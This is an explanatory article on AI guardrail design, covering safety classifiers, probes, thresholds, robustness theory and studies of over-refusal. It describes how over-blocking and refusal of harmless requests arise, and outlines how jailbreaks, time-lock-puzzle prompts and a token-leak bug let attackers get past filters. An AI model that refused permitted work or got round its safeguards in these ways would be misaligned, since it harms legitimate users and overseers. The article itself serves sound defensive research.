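# Designing AI guardrails that resist attack, cope with unfamiliar inputs and do not over-block

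## What a guardrail is and the three ways it can fail

A guardrail is a check that runs alongside an AI model (the guarded model) while people use it, and stops, redirects or reports exchanges that the developer's policy prohibits. An exchange is a user's input and the model's response to it. Most guardrails depend on a safety classifier, a trained component, often a smaller AI model, that scores how likely an exchange is to break the policy. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing company Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, the classifier's only job is to sort content into safe and unsafe and name the policy that unsafe content breaks.

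Developers want a guardrail to resist attempts to defeat it, work on inputs unlike its training examples, and allow harmless requests.

### The path of one request

Suppose someone pastes blood test results into a chatbot and asks what a raised liver enzyme means. An input check scores the text before the guarded model begins its answer. The score is low, so the request goes through. The model then writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an output check scores the answer too.

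An output check can hold back the response until the whole text has been scored, which makes the user wait, or it can score the text as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that scores the text as it appears. At every token, its output classifier estimated whether the complete response would be harmful, and the system cut the response off once the estimate passed a set limit. In the blood test example, the estimate stays low throughout and the user notices nothing.

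Blocking a request at the input avoids running the main model, while the output check catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some products use only one of these checks. Using two separate checks also leaves a gap, because a response can look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap with a single classifier that checks the input first and then, as the main model generates its response, reads the two together. In their red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to measure and repair it), serious breaches per query fell by about half, but the single classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced.

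If a score is too high, the system may refuse, halt the response or send the case for review. It may also fall back to a less capable model, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does for biology requests that its classifiers flag. All of these parts belong to the guardrail, and any of them can break. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, an attack appeared to beat the classifiers completely because a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

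### Why developers do not rely on trained refusals alone

Developers also train the guarded model itself to refuse some requests. This behaviour is part of the network that writes the answers, whereas a guardrail is a separate component. A user may not be able to tell which of the two stopped a request. Over-refusal is when the model declines a harmless request, and over-blocking is when a guardrail stops or downgrades a request that the policy allows.

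Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not protect it well enough against attack. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Sharma and colleagues tested a model with and without classifiers on jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of the classifiers' training. The model refused 14% of the attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. Because these attempts were designed to get past safeguards, the 14% doesn't show how often a model refuses plainly worded harmful requests. Anthropic reports in *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the first generation of classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind adds monitors because current methods of training models to reject harmful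 queries are not robust enough.

A separate check is also easier to change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier, all without needing a new version of Fable. Fallbacks on biology requests dropped by about 85% in the company's tests.

Relying on the guardrail alone, without trained refusals, would also be a mistake, because classifiers miss things too and the most elaborate ones cover only a few dangerous subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists safety training as one layer among several, and OpenAI tests for disallowed content with the outer safeguards switched off, so the model has to meet the company's standard unaided. Sharma and colleagues use a comparison from accident research, in which the layers are slices of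 Swiss cheese and solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. The comparison holds only to the extent that the layers fail on different inputs.

### Origins, and the kinds in use in 2026

The idea is older than chatbots. By the early 2000s email programs were using statistical filters that learned from messages people had marked as spam, and spammers were already misspelling words to get past them. Social networks later trained classifiers to find hate speech, nudity and terrorist propaganda, usually backed by human reviewers. In August 2022 OpenAI released a moderation tool that developers could add to their own products to score text for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was a language model fine-tuned to label both the user's prompts and the guarded model's responses. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) cites its creators,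 Inan and colleagues, for the input-output safeguard. For their 2025 system, Sharma and colleagues had a language model write training examples by following a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed.

In 2026 a company that wants a guardrail can rent one. OpenAI's Moderation API, Azure Content Safety and Amazon Bedrock Guardrails are hosted services that check text against a set of risk categories. It can also download an open-weight guard model and run it on its own machines. Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's Nemotron models are of this type, as is *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which covers many languages. Some guard models, among them OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian, take the policy as text at the moment of use, so an operator can change the rules without retraining anything. A general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt will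 do the job too, but slowly. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, put evaluators of this kind at typically five to ten times slower than dedicated classifiers. (They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails.)

The large AI developers build their own guardrails, which increasingly include an activation probe. This is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe needs almost no extra compute. Google DeepMind has put probes for cyberattack requests into Gemini, and OpenAI serves two of its three GPT-5.6 models with activation classifiers. Probes are less portable than text classifiers. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that implements one fixed policy for one model, and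 nobody can run it without access to that model's activations. Developers often combine the types in a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more.

### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

Whatever its type, a classifier of this sort ends in a number, typically between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the guardrail acts when the score is above it. Lowering the threshold catches more prohibited exchanges and flags more harmless ones; how to choose it is a design decision of its own. (A prompted language model may return only a verdict, with no score to adjust.)

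Every exchange then has one of four outcomes. The table lists them, with counts for an invented but realistic case in which 100 of 10 million exchanges are prohibited.

| | Policy prohibits the exchange (100) | Policy allows the exchange (9,999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail flags it | Caught, or true positive: 95 | False alarm, or false positive: about 5,000 |
| Guardrail does not flag it | Missed, or false negative: 5 | Left alone, or true negative: about 9,994,900 |

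Three ratios summarise the table:

- Recall is the share of prohibited exchanges that the guardrail flags, here 95 out of 100, or 95%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of allowed exchanges that it flags, here about 5,000 out of 9,999,900, or 0.05%.
- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are in fact prohibited, here 95 out of about 5,095, or roughly 2%.

These measures often go by other names. Kumar and colleagues call the share of harmful outputs that get through "residual risk" (100% minus recall). Artificial Analysis reports specificity, the share of safe content allowed (100% minus the false-positive rate).

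### Why most flags are wrong

A guardrail with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% sounds accurate, yet about 98% of its flags fall on harmless exchanges. The cause is the base rate, meaning how common prohibited exchanges are in the first place. In the example it is 1 in 100,000. Among 100,000 exchanges the guardrail will probably catch the single prohibited one, and it will also flag 0.05% of the other 99,999, which is 50. With π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate:

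precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When the share of harmful inputs, π, is tiny, most flagged inputs are false positives, so precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate, f. Perfect recall would leave precision at about 2%, while cutting f from 0.05% to 0.005% would raise it to about 16%.

The figures in this calculation are realistic, though they don't all come from one system. The 95% comes from Sharma and colleagues' jailbreak test. The 0.05% comes from a later system, which Cunningham and colleagues ran silently on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strictly, it is the share of all traffic that the system flagged. But if prohibited exchanges are as rare as assumed here, at most one of the 50 flags in every 100,000 exchanges could be correct, so the share of harmless exchanges flagged is nearly the same. The base rate is an assumption. For comparison, OpenAI forecast that,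 before any outer safeguards, about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. Requests for help with weapons are presumably rarer.

Precision measured on a test set can therefore be much higher than precision in real use. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, one of the public datasets that Artificial Analysis used, are toxic. With that share of toxic prompts, the same guardrail would have a precision of about 99%, even though its recall and false-positive rate had not changed. Spam filters can reach high precision more easily because a large share of email is spam.

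A guardrail with low precision can still be useful. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it flags one harmless request in 2,000, which most users can tolerate if the flag only leads to a second check or a fallback. But a single flag is weak evidence against the person who triggered it. Suspending accounts after one flag would suspend about 50 innocent people for every guilty one.

### Three populations, three kinds of error

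The one-in-2,000 rate is also an average, and false alarms are not spread evenly across users. Someone planning a holiday may never see one, while a nurse or a security engineer may see them every week. Misses are uneven too, so it helps to sort both kinds of error by who the user is.

Some users are attackers who disguise harmful requests. A person who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen might present the work as vaccine research, which is plausible because, as Anthropic points out, making a live vaccine does require growing the pathogen. If the guardrail allows the harmful request, the error is called a miss. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across most prohibited requests in a domain, because a non-expert would need reliable answers to a long series of questions. Attackers also learn from being blocked and try again, so a guardrail's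 recall on past attempts may not hold for new ones.

Other users aren't attacking the guardrail, but their inputs are unlike its training data. Engineers call this difference distribution shift, or drift when it builds up over time. For example, a programmer might paste in an entire code repository with one question at the end, when the classifier has learned only from short prompts. Or someone might ask a harmless question in a language that appeared in the training data mainly as a disguise for harmful requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a classifier may then treat the language itself as a sign of danger. Unfamiliar inputs can lead a guardrail to block harmless requests or to miss harmful ones.

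Over-blocking affects the largest group of users by far, ordinary people with harmless requests. For example, a student asks how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened, and the guardrail treats the question as a request for help with hacking. Kramár and colleagues use this question as a hard negative, a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one. When they prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a classifier, it flagged 0.3% of everyday short requests and 14% of the hard negatives. Some over-blocking is deliberate. Anthropic keeps a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

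A single accuracy figure shows almost none of this. The guardrail in the table classifies about 99.95% of exchanges correctly, but one that never flagged anything would reach 99.999%, because it would misclassify only the 100 prohibited exchanges.

Weighted averages are better, but they can still hide a serious failure. Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers on nine datasets and combined the results into one error figure, in which false alarms on everyday requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. One probe, trained only on short prompts, had an overall error of 3.5%, yet it missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks inside very long inputs. It averaged its evidence over the whole text, so a harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changed the average. Another probe, which added up the highest token scores instead, missed none of the long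 attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

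## Do the three aims have to conflict?

Guardrail developers often speak of a trade-off between catching harmful requests and leaving harmless ones alone. If only a classifier's threshold changes, it can catch more harmful requests only by flagging more harmless ones. But a better classifier can often reduce both errors. A developer who thinks the trade-off rules this out may keep adjusting a threshold for months when retraining the classifier would do more.

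### Moving the threshold and improving the classifier

To illustrate the difference, suppose a classifier scores requests from four groups, and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary harmless requests have an average score of 0. Harmless requests unlike the training data average 1, because the classifier mistakes some of their unusual features for signs of danger. Harmful requests that an attacker has disguised average 1.5, and openly harmful ones average 3.

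Write t for the threshold, μ for the centre of a group, and Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The guardrail then flags this share of the group:

flagged = 1 − Φ(t − μ)

The guardrail misses a share Φ(t − μ) of each harmful group. With the threshold at 2, t − μ is 0.5 for disguised harmful requests, so the guardrail misses Φ(0.5), or 69%, of them. The table gives the error for every group at two thresholds, and then for an improved classifier.

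| Group | Error | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1 | Better classifier, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless | Flagged | 2.3% | 16% | 2.3% |
| Unfamiliar harmless | Flagged | 16% | 50% | 6.7% |
| Disguised harmful | Missed | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| Openly harmful | Missed | 16% | 2.3% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 more than halves the number of disguised requests the guardrail misses, but it then flags half of the unfamiliar harmless requests and one in six ordinary ones. Every choice of threshold involves this trade-off. Any request that scores above 2 also scores above 1, so a lower threshold can only add flags, and some of them will be on harmless requests. This holds for any distribution of scores, not just bell curves.

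Suppose the developer retrains the classifier on more unusual harmless requests and more disguised attacks. The centre of the unfamiliar harmless group falls from 1 to 0.5, and the centre of the disguised harmful group rises from 1.5 to 2.5. With the threshold still at 2, the new classifier misses 31% of disguised harmful requests and flags 6.7% of unfamiliar harmless ones. The old classifier missed the same share of disguised requests at threshold 1, but it flagged 50% of unfamiliar harmless ones. No group has a higher error rate than it had with the old classifier at threshold 2.

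What limits a classifier is how far apart it places the harmless and harmful groups. If f is the false-positive rate for a harmless group, m the miss rate for a harmful group, and z the inverse of Φ, then

z(1 − f) + z(1 − m) = distance between the two centres

The threshold determines how the distance is split between the two terms, but increasing the distance requires a different classifier. In the original model the two middle groups are only 0.5 apart, so every threshold gives poor results for at least one of them. Achieving 95% recall with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, as in the earlier base-rate example, requires a distance of about 4.9.

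The model leaves out the fact that attackers rewrite blocked requests and try again, which gives them partial control over where the disguised group sits. Better separation lasts only if rewriting a request to lower its score also makes it less useful to the attacker. Several theorems describe situations in which no classifier can achieve that.

### When robustness costs accuracy

The best-known theorem on this question comes from research on image classifiers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that in one simple setting, a very accurate classifier must be easy to attack.

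Each of their examples belongs to one of two classes and has many numerical features. One strong feature matches the correct class, say, 95% of the time. The other features are weak, because the average of each is offset only slightly towards the correct class. A classifier that averages enough weak features is right more than 99% of the time. The attacker may shift every feature by a small amount, twice the size of the offset. This hardly affects the strong feature, but it moves the averages of all the weak features towards the wrong class, so a classifier that relies on them is right less than 1% of the time.

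The theorem covers every possible classifier for these data. If p is the reliability of the strong feature and a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p at 95%, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary examples can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% in both conditions. To do better than 95% on ordinary examples, a classifier has to follow the hints when they contradict the strong feature, and an attacker can create that contradiction at will. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data's structure.

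For a guardrail, by analogy, the faint hints might be a request's vocabulary, tone or language, and the strong feature might be what the answer would enable someone to do. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes the general problem as reliance on shortcut correlations, which raise accuracy on familiar data but fail when conditions change. It proposes relying instead on features that cause the label, because these remain predictive.

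The analogy has limits. Tsipras and colleagues assume that no classifier for their data is both robust and more than 99% accurate, and whether this holds for harmful requests is an empirical question. Their attacker makes small numerical changes, while people attacking a guardrail can rewrite the whole text as long as the guarded model still gives a useful answer. The trade-off also had an exception in their image experiments, where training against attacks improved ordinary accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. A guardrail developer with few examples of a new kind of attack may be in a similar position.

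Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. In one extreme example, the two classes alternate in stripes exactly as wide as the attacker's reach. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can defeat it on every input. A classifier that labels everything positive, like a guardrail that blocks every request, is wrong half the time with or without an attacker, and no classifier can do better under attack.

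The conflict in that example depends on the narrow stripes. Where the classes lie further apart, the boundary can run through the gap. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that both fit their training data perfectly, one of which resists attack better because its boundary stays further from the data. Their training method, TRADES, has a setting for how much weight to give robustness. In an image test, it reached about 57% accuracy under attack, while the earlier defences they compared it with reached no more than about 47%. Developers therefore have reason to expect a trade-off on some tasks, but they can't use the theory to predict how large it will be for a particular guardrail.

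### Limits on what any filter can catch

More recently, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computing to solve. The attacker's prompt hides a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve it, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

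In the toy model's terms, the distance between the two groups is zero. The filter must flag both kinds of prompt at almost the same rate, so if it flags 1% of the innocent prompts, it will catch only about 1% of the attacks.

This result needs strong assumptions. The filter must be considerably weaker than the model and have no access to its internals, and time-lock puzzles must be as hard to solve as cryptographers believe. Most importantly, the theorem shows only that such a model exists, and the authors built the one in the proof for that purpose. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts that cost more than $60 million. The result is a good reason not to promise that a prompt filter will stop everything, but it is weak evidence about how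 often today's filters fail.

Many current guardrails also fall outside the prompt theorem. An activation probe reads the model's internals, which the theorem's filter cannot do. An output check reads the answer, where the harmful content may be explicit. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem for output filters, which applies even when the filter uses more computing power than the model. Their proof uses a measure of harm constructed so that no efficient filter can evaluate it. They point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The difficult cases are closer to their example of a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

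Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, an error-free filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on every program that would cause harm when run is undecidable, because no algorithm can work out what every program will do. For an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

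"Infinitely many" texts may still mean almost none in practice, since users might never request any of them. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate, and that perfect enforcement remains possible in some cases, including when outputs have a maximum length. They therefore advise rewriting any absolute ban on content defined by its meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker.

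### Evidence from models' own refusals

The statistic that most directly suggests a trade-off comes from tests of models without a separate guardrail. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models on about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 600 toxic ones. Models that refused more toxic prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that ranking the models by either refusal rate gives the same order.

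Some pairs of models break the pattern by a wide margin. GPT-3.5 Turbo (the January 2024 version) and GPT-4 Turbo each refused 12.7% of the harmless prompts, but GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 37.9% of the toxic ones and GPT-4 Turbo only 3.5%. Claude 3 Opus accepted slightly fewer toxic prompts than GPT-4 Turbo (1.9%) but refused 91% of the harmless ones. All of these models are now old, but they show that even when the two rates are strongly correlated across models, models with similar levels of safety can differ greatly in how many harmless prompts they refuse.

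A correlation across models also mixes differences in quality with differences in what developers wanted. Changing one model and measuring the effect is more informative. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected around 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more harmless ones. Mistral Large rejected around 20% more toxic prompts and only 10% more harmless ones. Most of the jailbreak defences they tried also increased both kinds of refusal. These changes act much like a lower threshold for refusal, although the increase in harmless prompts refused, relative to toxic ones, varies from model to model.

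A newer study, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), appears to contradict the earlier correlation. It audited 21 models with downloadable weights and compared how often each refused harmless prompts with how often it gave harmful responses to toxic ones. If there were a trade-off, models that refused more would give fewer harmful responses, so the correlation would be negative. It was −0.032, which is practically zero.

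Four of the models show why, using the audit's results on OR-Bench prompts:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit a trade-off. Qwen does well on both measures and Airavata does badly on both, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Removing Airavata alone strengthens the correlation in the audit's OR-Bench results to about −0.38. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers, is about −0.32 with all the models included. These correlations would suggest a weak trade-off, but with so few models they could easily be due to chance.

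Several other differences help to explain how both studies can be right:

- **The models.** Cui and colleagues included leading commercial models, many with extensive safety training. Al Hasan and Biswas included only open-weight models, some of them small regional ones that may simply be poor at telling harmful from harmless.
- **The harmless prompts.** The hard prompts in the 2024 study are ones that at least three large or recent models had already refused, which exaggerates the differences between cautious and permissive models. Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of them, against 11.12% of the OR-Bench prompts in the audit.
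- **The definition of safety.** The 2024 correlation uses refusals of toxic prompts. The audit also counts an answer as safe if the model responds to a toxic prompt without saying anything harmful, so a model can do well without refusing.
- **The judges.** Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the responses. Their refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-response rates at only 0.356. Errors in grading tend to weaken any correlation that exists.

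Together, the two studies suggest that many developers have made their models safer by accepting extra refusals, and that some have made theirs safer without them. This is only indirect evidence about guardrails, because neither study tested a separate classifier.

### Evidence from separate guardrails

The "no free lunch" hypothesis of Kumar and colleagues is that any attempt to block more harmful content must reduce either usefulness or usability. False alarms and delays both count as reductions in usability. They tested guardrails on five sets of attacks and five sets of prompts that were mostly ordinary or sensitive but harmless. They scored each guardrail with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

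Some of their results fit the hypothesis well. Replacing a simple prompt with a detailed one raised Mistral Large's score as a classifier from 0.782 to 0.929 on a set of jailbreaks, but lowered it from 0.951 to 0.882 on harmless prompts that look harmful. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with a smaller loss, gaining 0.090 on the jailbreaks and losing 0.013 on the harmless prompts. But asking Mistral Large to reason step by step gave lower scores than the detailed prompt on both sets, 0.842 and 0.825, even though it used more computing and took more than eight seconds per request.

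The comparison between products is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Enkrypt AI's hosted guardrail scored higher than the one from Guardrails AI on all ten datasets and was faster. Because the authors work for Enkrypt AI, the ranking needs independent confirmation, but if it's correct, the weaker product could improve on every measure in the study. The results support the conclusion that no product was best at everything, but they don't show that improving on one measure always makes another worse.

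Other comparisons have also produced mixed results. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected more attacks than two rival methods, but also 1.83% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.06% and 0.17% for the rivals. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested guardrails for AI systems that act in physical settings, found that none ranked first in all three of defence, usability and speed. These comparisons cover only existing products, and a better one could appear soon.

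Adding more safeguards, however, can increase over-blocking, because their false alarms add up when any one of them can stop a request. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested individual safeguards on 100 harmless prompts and found that each left between 8% and 39% unanswered. Across six of them, each tested separately, 56% of the prompts went unanswered with at least one. The two safeguards with the 8% rate blocked no harmless prompts themselves, so those refusals came from the model. Adding layers can therefore make a guardrail harder to beat without making it better at recognising harmless requests.

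There is also direct evidence that better classifiers can reduce both errors. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 guard models on the same 1,993 prompts and found F1 scores from about 40% to 91%. Because 57% of the prompts are unsafe, flagging every prompt would have scored about 73%, so a low score may only reflect a badly chosen threshold. A score of 91% is stronger evidence because it requires precision and recall of at least 84% each, which a guard model can't achieve by flagging everything or almost nothing.

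Successive versions of one design allow a closer comparison. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes a guardrail called ARBITER, which caught 96.15% of the harmful prompts in a jailbreak dataset. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that ARBITER's successor, LR-GUARD, caught 96.70% and raised fewer false alarms on a separate set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary. The gain in recall is only about half a percentage point, and both guardrails were tested on a fixed dataset rather than against attackers who could adapt. Constitutional Classifiers++ is stronger evidence because several measures improved together and the system also faced live red-teaming.

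## Writing the policy and the training examples

A classifier learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using examples labelled according to a written policy. If that policy bans a whole topic, a classifier that applies it perfectly will block every harmless question on the topic. The false-positive rate won't reveal the problem, because the test labels follow the same policy and those blocks therefore count as correct.

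Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5's original biology safeguards to "block most queries tied to biology work", a spokesperson said in Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). The safeguards sent basic questions about cancer to a less capable model. Retraining on rewritten rules removed most of these fallbacks in the company's tests.

### A policy in four categories

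Anthropic used narrower categories for cybersecurity, where many tasks are dual use, meaning they can help both attackers and defenders. When it redeployed Fable 5, it published a policy that sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Reason for the boundary | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block |
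| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Security professionals do this work every day, but it imitates a real attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | The work tends to help defence more than attack | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
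| Benign | Secure coding; analysing logs | The work improves security and offers little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

The line between prohibited and high-risk use depends on a judgement about the balance of benefits. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders also move data out of systems and evade detection tools, but it prohibits both because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

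High-risk requests are also difficult because a legitimate one may read exactly like a malicious one. In a penetration test, a company hires someone to break into its own systems, and only the company's permission distinguishes the tester's request from an attacker's. A classifier can't verify that permission from the text, and better training data would not solve this, so Anthropic plans to rely on access controls.

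For vulnerability finding, the line between high and low risk depends on what other AI models can do. If many widely available models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable to find it too, because defenders gain more from knowing about it than attackers do. If only Fable can find it, the request is high-risk. The line moves as other models improve, so a training example can need a new label even though its text hasn't changed.

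The benign list is specific enough to separate tasks that share a vocabulary. It includes taking malware apart to see how it works, while debugging malware is prohibited. A rule against "malware" would have blocked both. The list also includes high-level descriptions of cyberattacks. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give a reason for allowing these in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They argue that choosing between full compliance and refusal works badly for dual-use questions, because a model can often answer them safely at a high level. They were writing about trained refusals, but a guardrail that can only allow or block has the same problem.

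Anthropic also lists what the cybersecurity classifiers should ignore, including game cheating, captcha solving and fraud with no cyber element. Some of these have their own classifiers. Without such a list, people labelling examples might mark anything dishonest as a cyberattack.

### Three ways to give a classifier its policy

Developers can generate training examples from a written constitution, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies the same idea to a guard model that anyone can download. The smallest version has 0.8 billion parameters, and its model card, *HaloGuard1 Gen 0.8B*, lists 29 harmful categories that the model can assign to a user's input. The model learned the rules during training, so it doesn't need a long policy with each request.

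This approach can also be the most accurate. In the *Technical Report* (2025) on its policy-reading guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better. But when the policy changes, the developer has to rewrite the rules, produce new examples, retrain the classifier and test it again. An operator who disagrees with the rules has to do the same.

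Another way is to give the operator some discretion through graded labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial content is harmful in some settings or under some policies. The operator can choose to treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The team had few examples of controversial content, so it found more by looking for disagreement. It split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones, which made one model stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and any example on which the two disagreed became controversial. (The report contradicts itself about which mix produced the stricter model.)

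The extra grade helps because datasets follow different policies. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 71.1% on ToxicChat, which has permissive labels, and 86.1% on Aegis, which has strict ones. With it, loose mode reached 80.9% on ToxicChat and strict mode reached 90.9% on Aegis. With the wrong mode, the scores fell to 66.2% on ToxicChat and 75.3% on Aegis.

The Qwen Team's headline averages use the better-scoring mode for each set of prompts. Across seven English sets, this gives the largest model an average of 90.0%. In either mode alone, it averages about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of a rival, PolyGuard.

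An operator whose policy becomes stricter can switch modes immediately. Because the model also assigns a category, the operator could be strict about self-harm and lenient about politics. But the categories are fixed, so a shop that wants to stop its chatbot from discussing competitors' prices has no category to use.

Guard models that read the policy at run time, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, remove this limit. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts:

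- instructions for the task and the form of the answer
- definitions of key terms
- criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't
- four to six short examples near the boundary, some on each side of it.

Early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens is the best length. The guide also recommends avoiding words such as "generally", stating which rule wins when two conflict, and sending ambiguous cases to a human reviewer.

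Operators can test new policy wording on old content before adopting it. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that an update takes hours rather than weeks.

This flexibility reduces accuracy and requires more computing. When OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model on several policies at once, it labelled 46.3% of the content correctly under every policy. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 43.2%, and a similar internal model at OpenAI scored 52.2%. These figures are low partly because one wrong label made the whole answer count as wrong. But OpenAI also found that each additional policy reduces accuracy slightly, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run on everything.

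Some newer guards select the relevant policy before they judge the content. The guard in *RePolicy* (2026) reads a short description of each policy in a library, then reads the full text of only those it selects. *Jev-Guard* (2026) works through a tree of policies that the operator can edit. The whole process takes 240 milliseconds on average. The guard found the right place in the tree in 93.1% of tests, but when it doesn't, it may apply the wrong rules.

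### Whether guards follow the rules they read

Editing a policy is useful only if the guard's verdicts change with it, and several experiments suggest that they often don't. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took content that violated a list of rules and deleted only the violated rules, so that the content was safe under those that remained. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained to apply written policies, changed its verdict to safe in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it could reason first. Shuffling the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

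Li and colleagues built a guard, LPG, to avoid these failures. It has to name the violated rule with each unsafe verdict, and they trained it on constantly changing lists of rules so that it couldn't memorise them. Later, in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) replaced the violated rule with one that allowed the same behaviour. LPG correctly identified the position of the governing rule 91% to 95% of the time but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, so it could find the right rule without applying it.

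In a second experiment, Sadhu and colleagues made sure a guard couldn't succeed by looking at the rule or the case alone. Each of their 200 templates had two rules and two cases, and each case broke one rule and complied with the other. For example, one rule might require a firm to delete records within 90 days and the other to keep them for at least 90 days, with records kept for 30 days in one case and 400 in the other.

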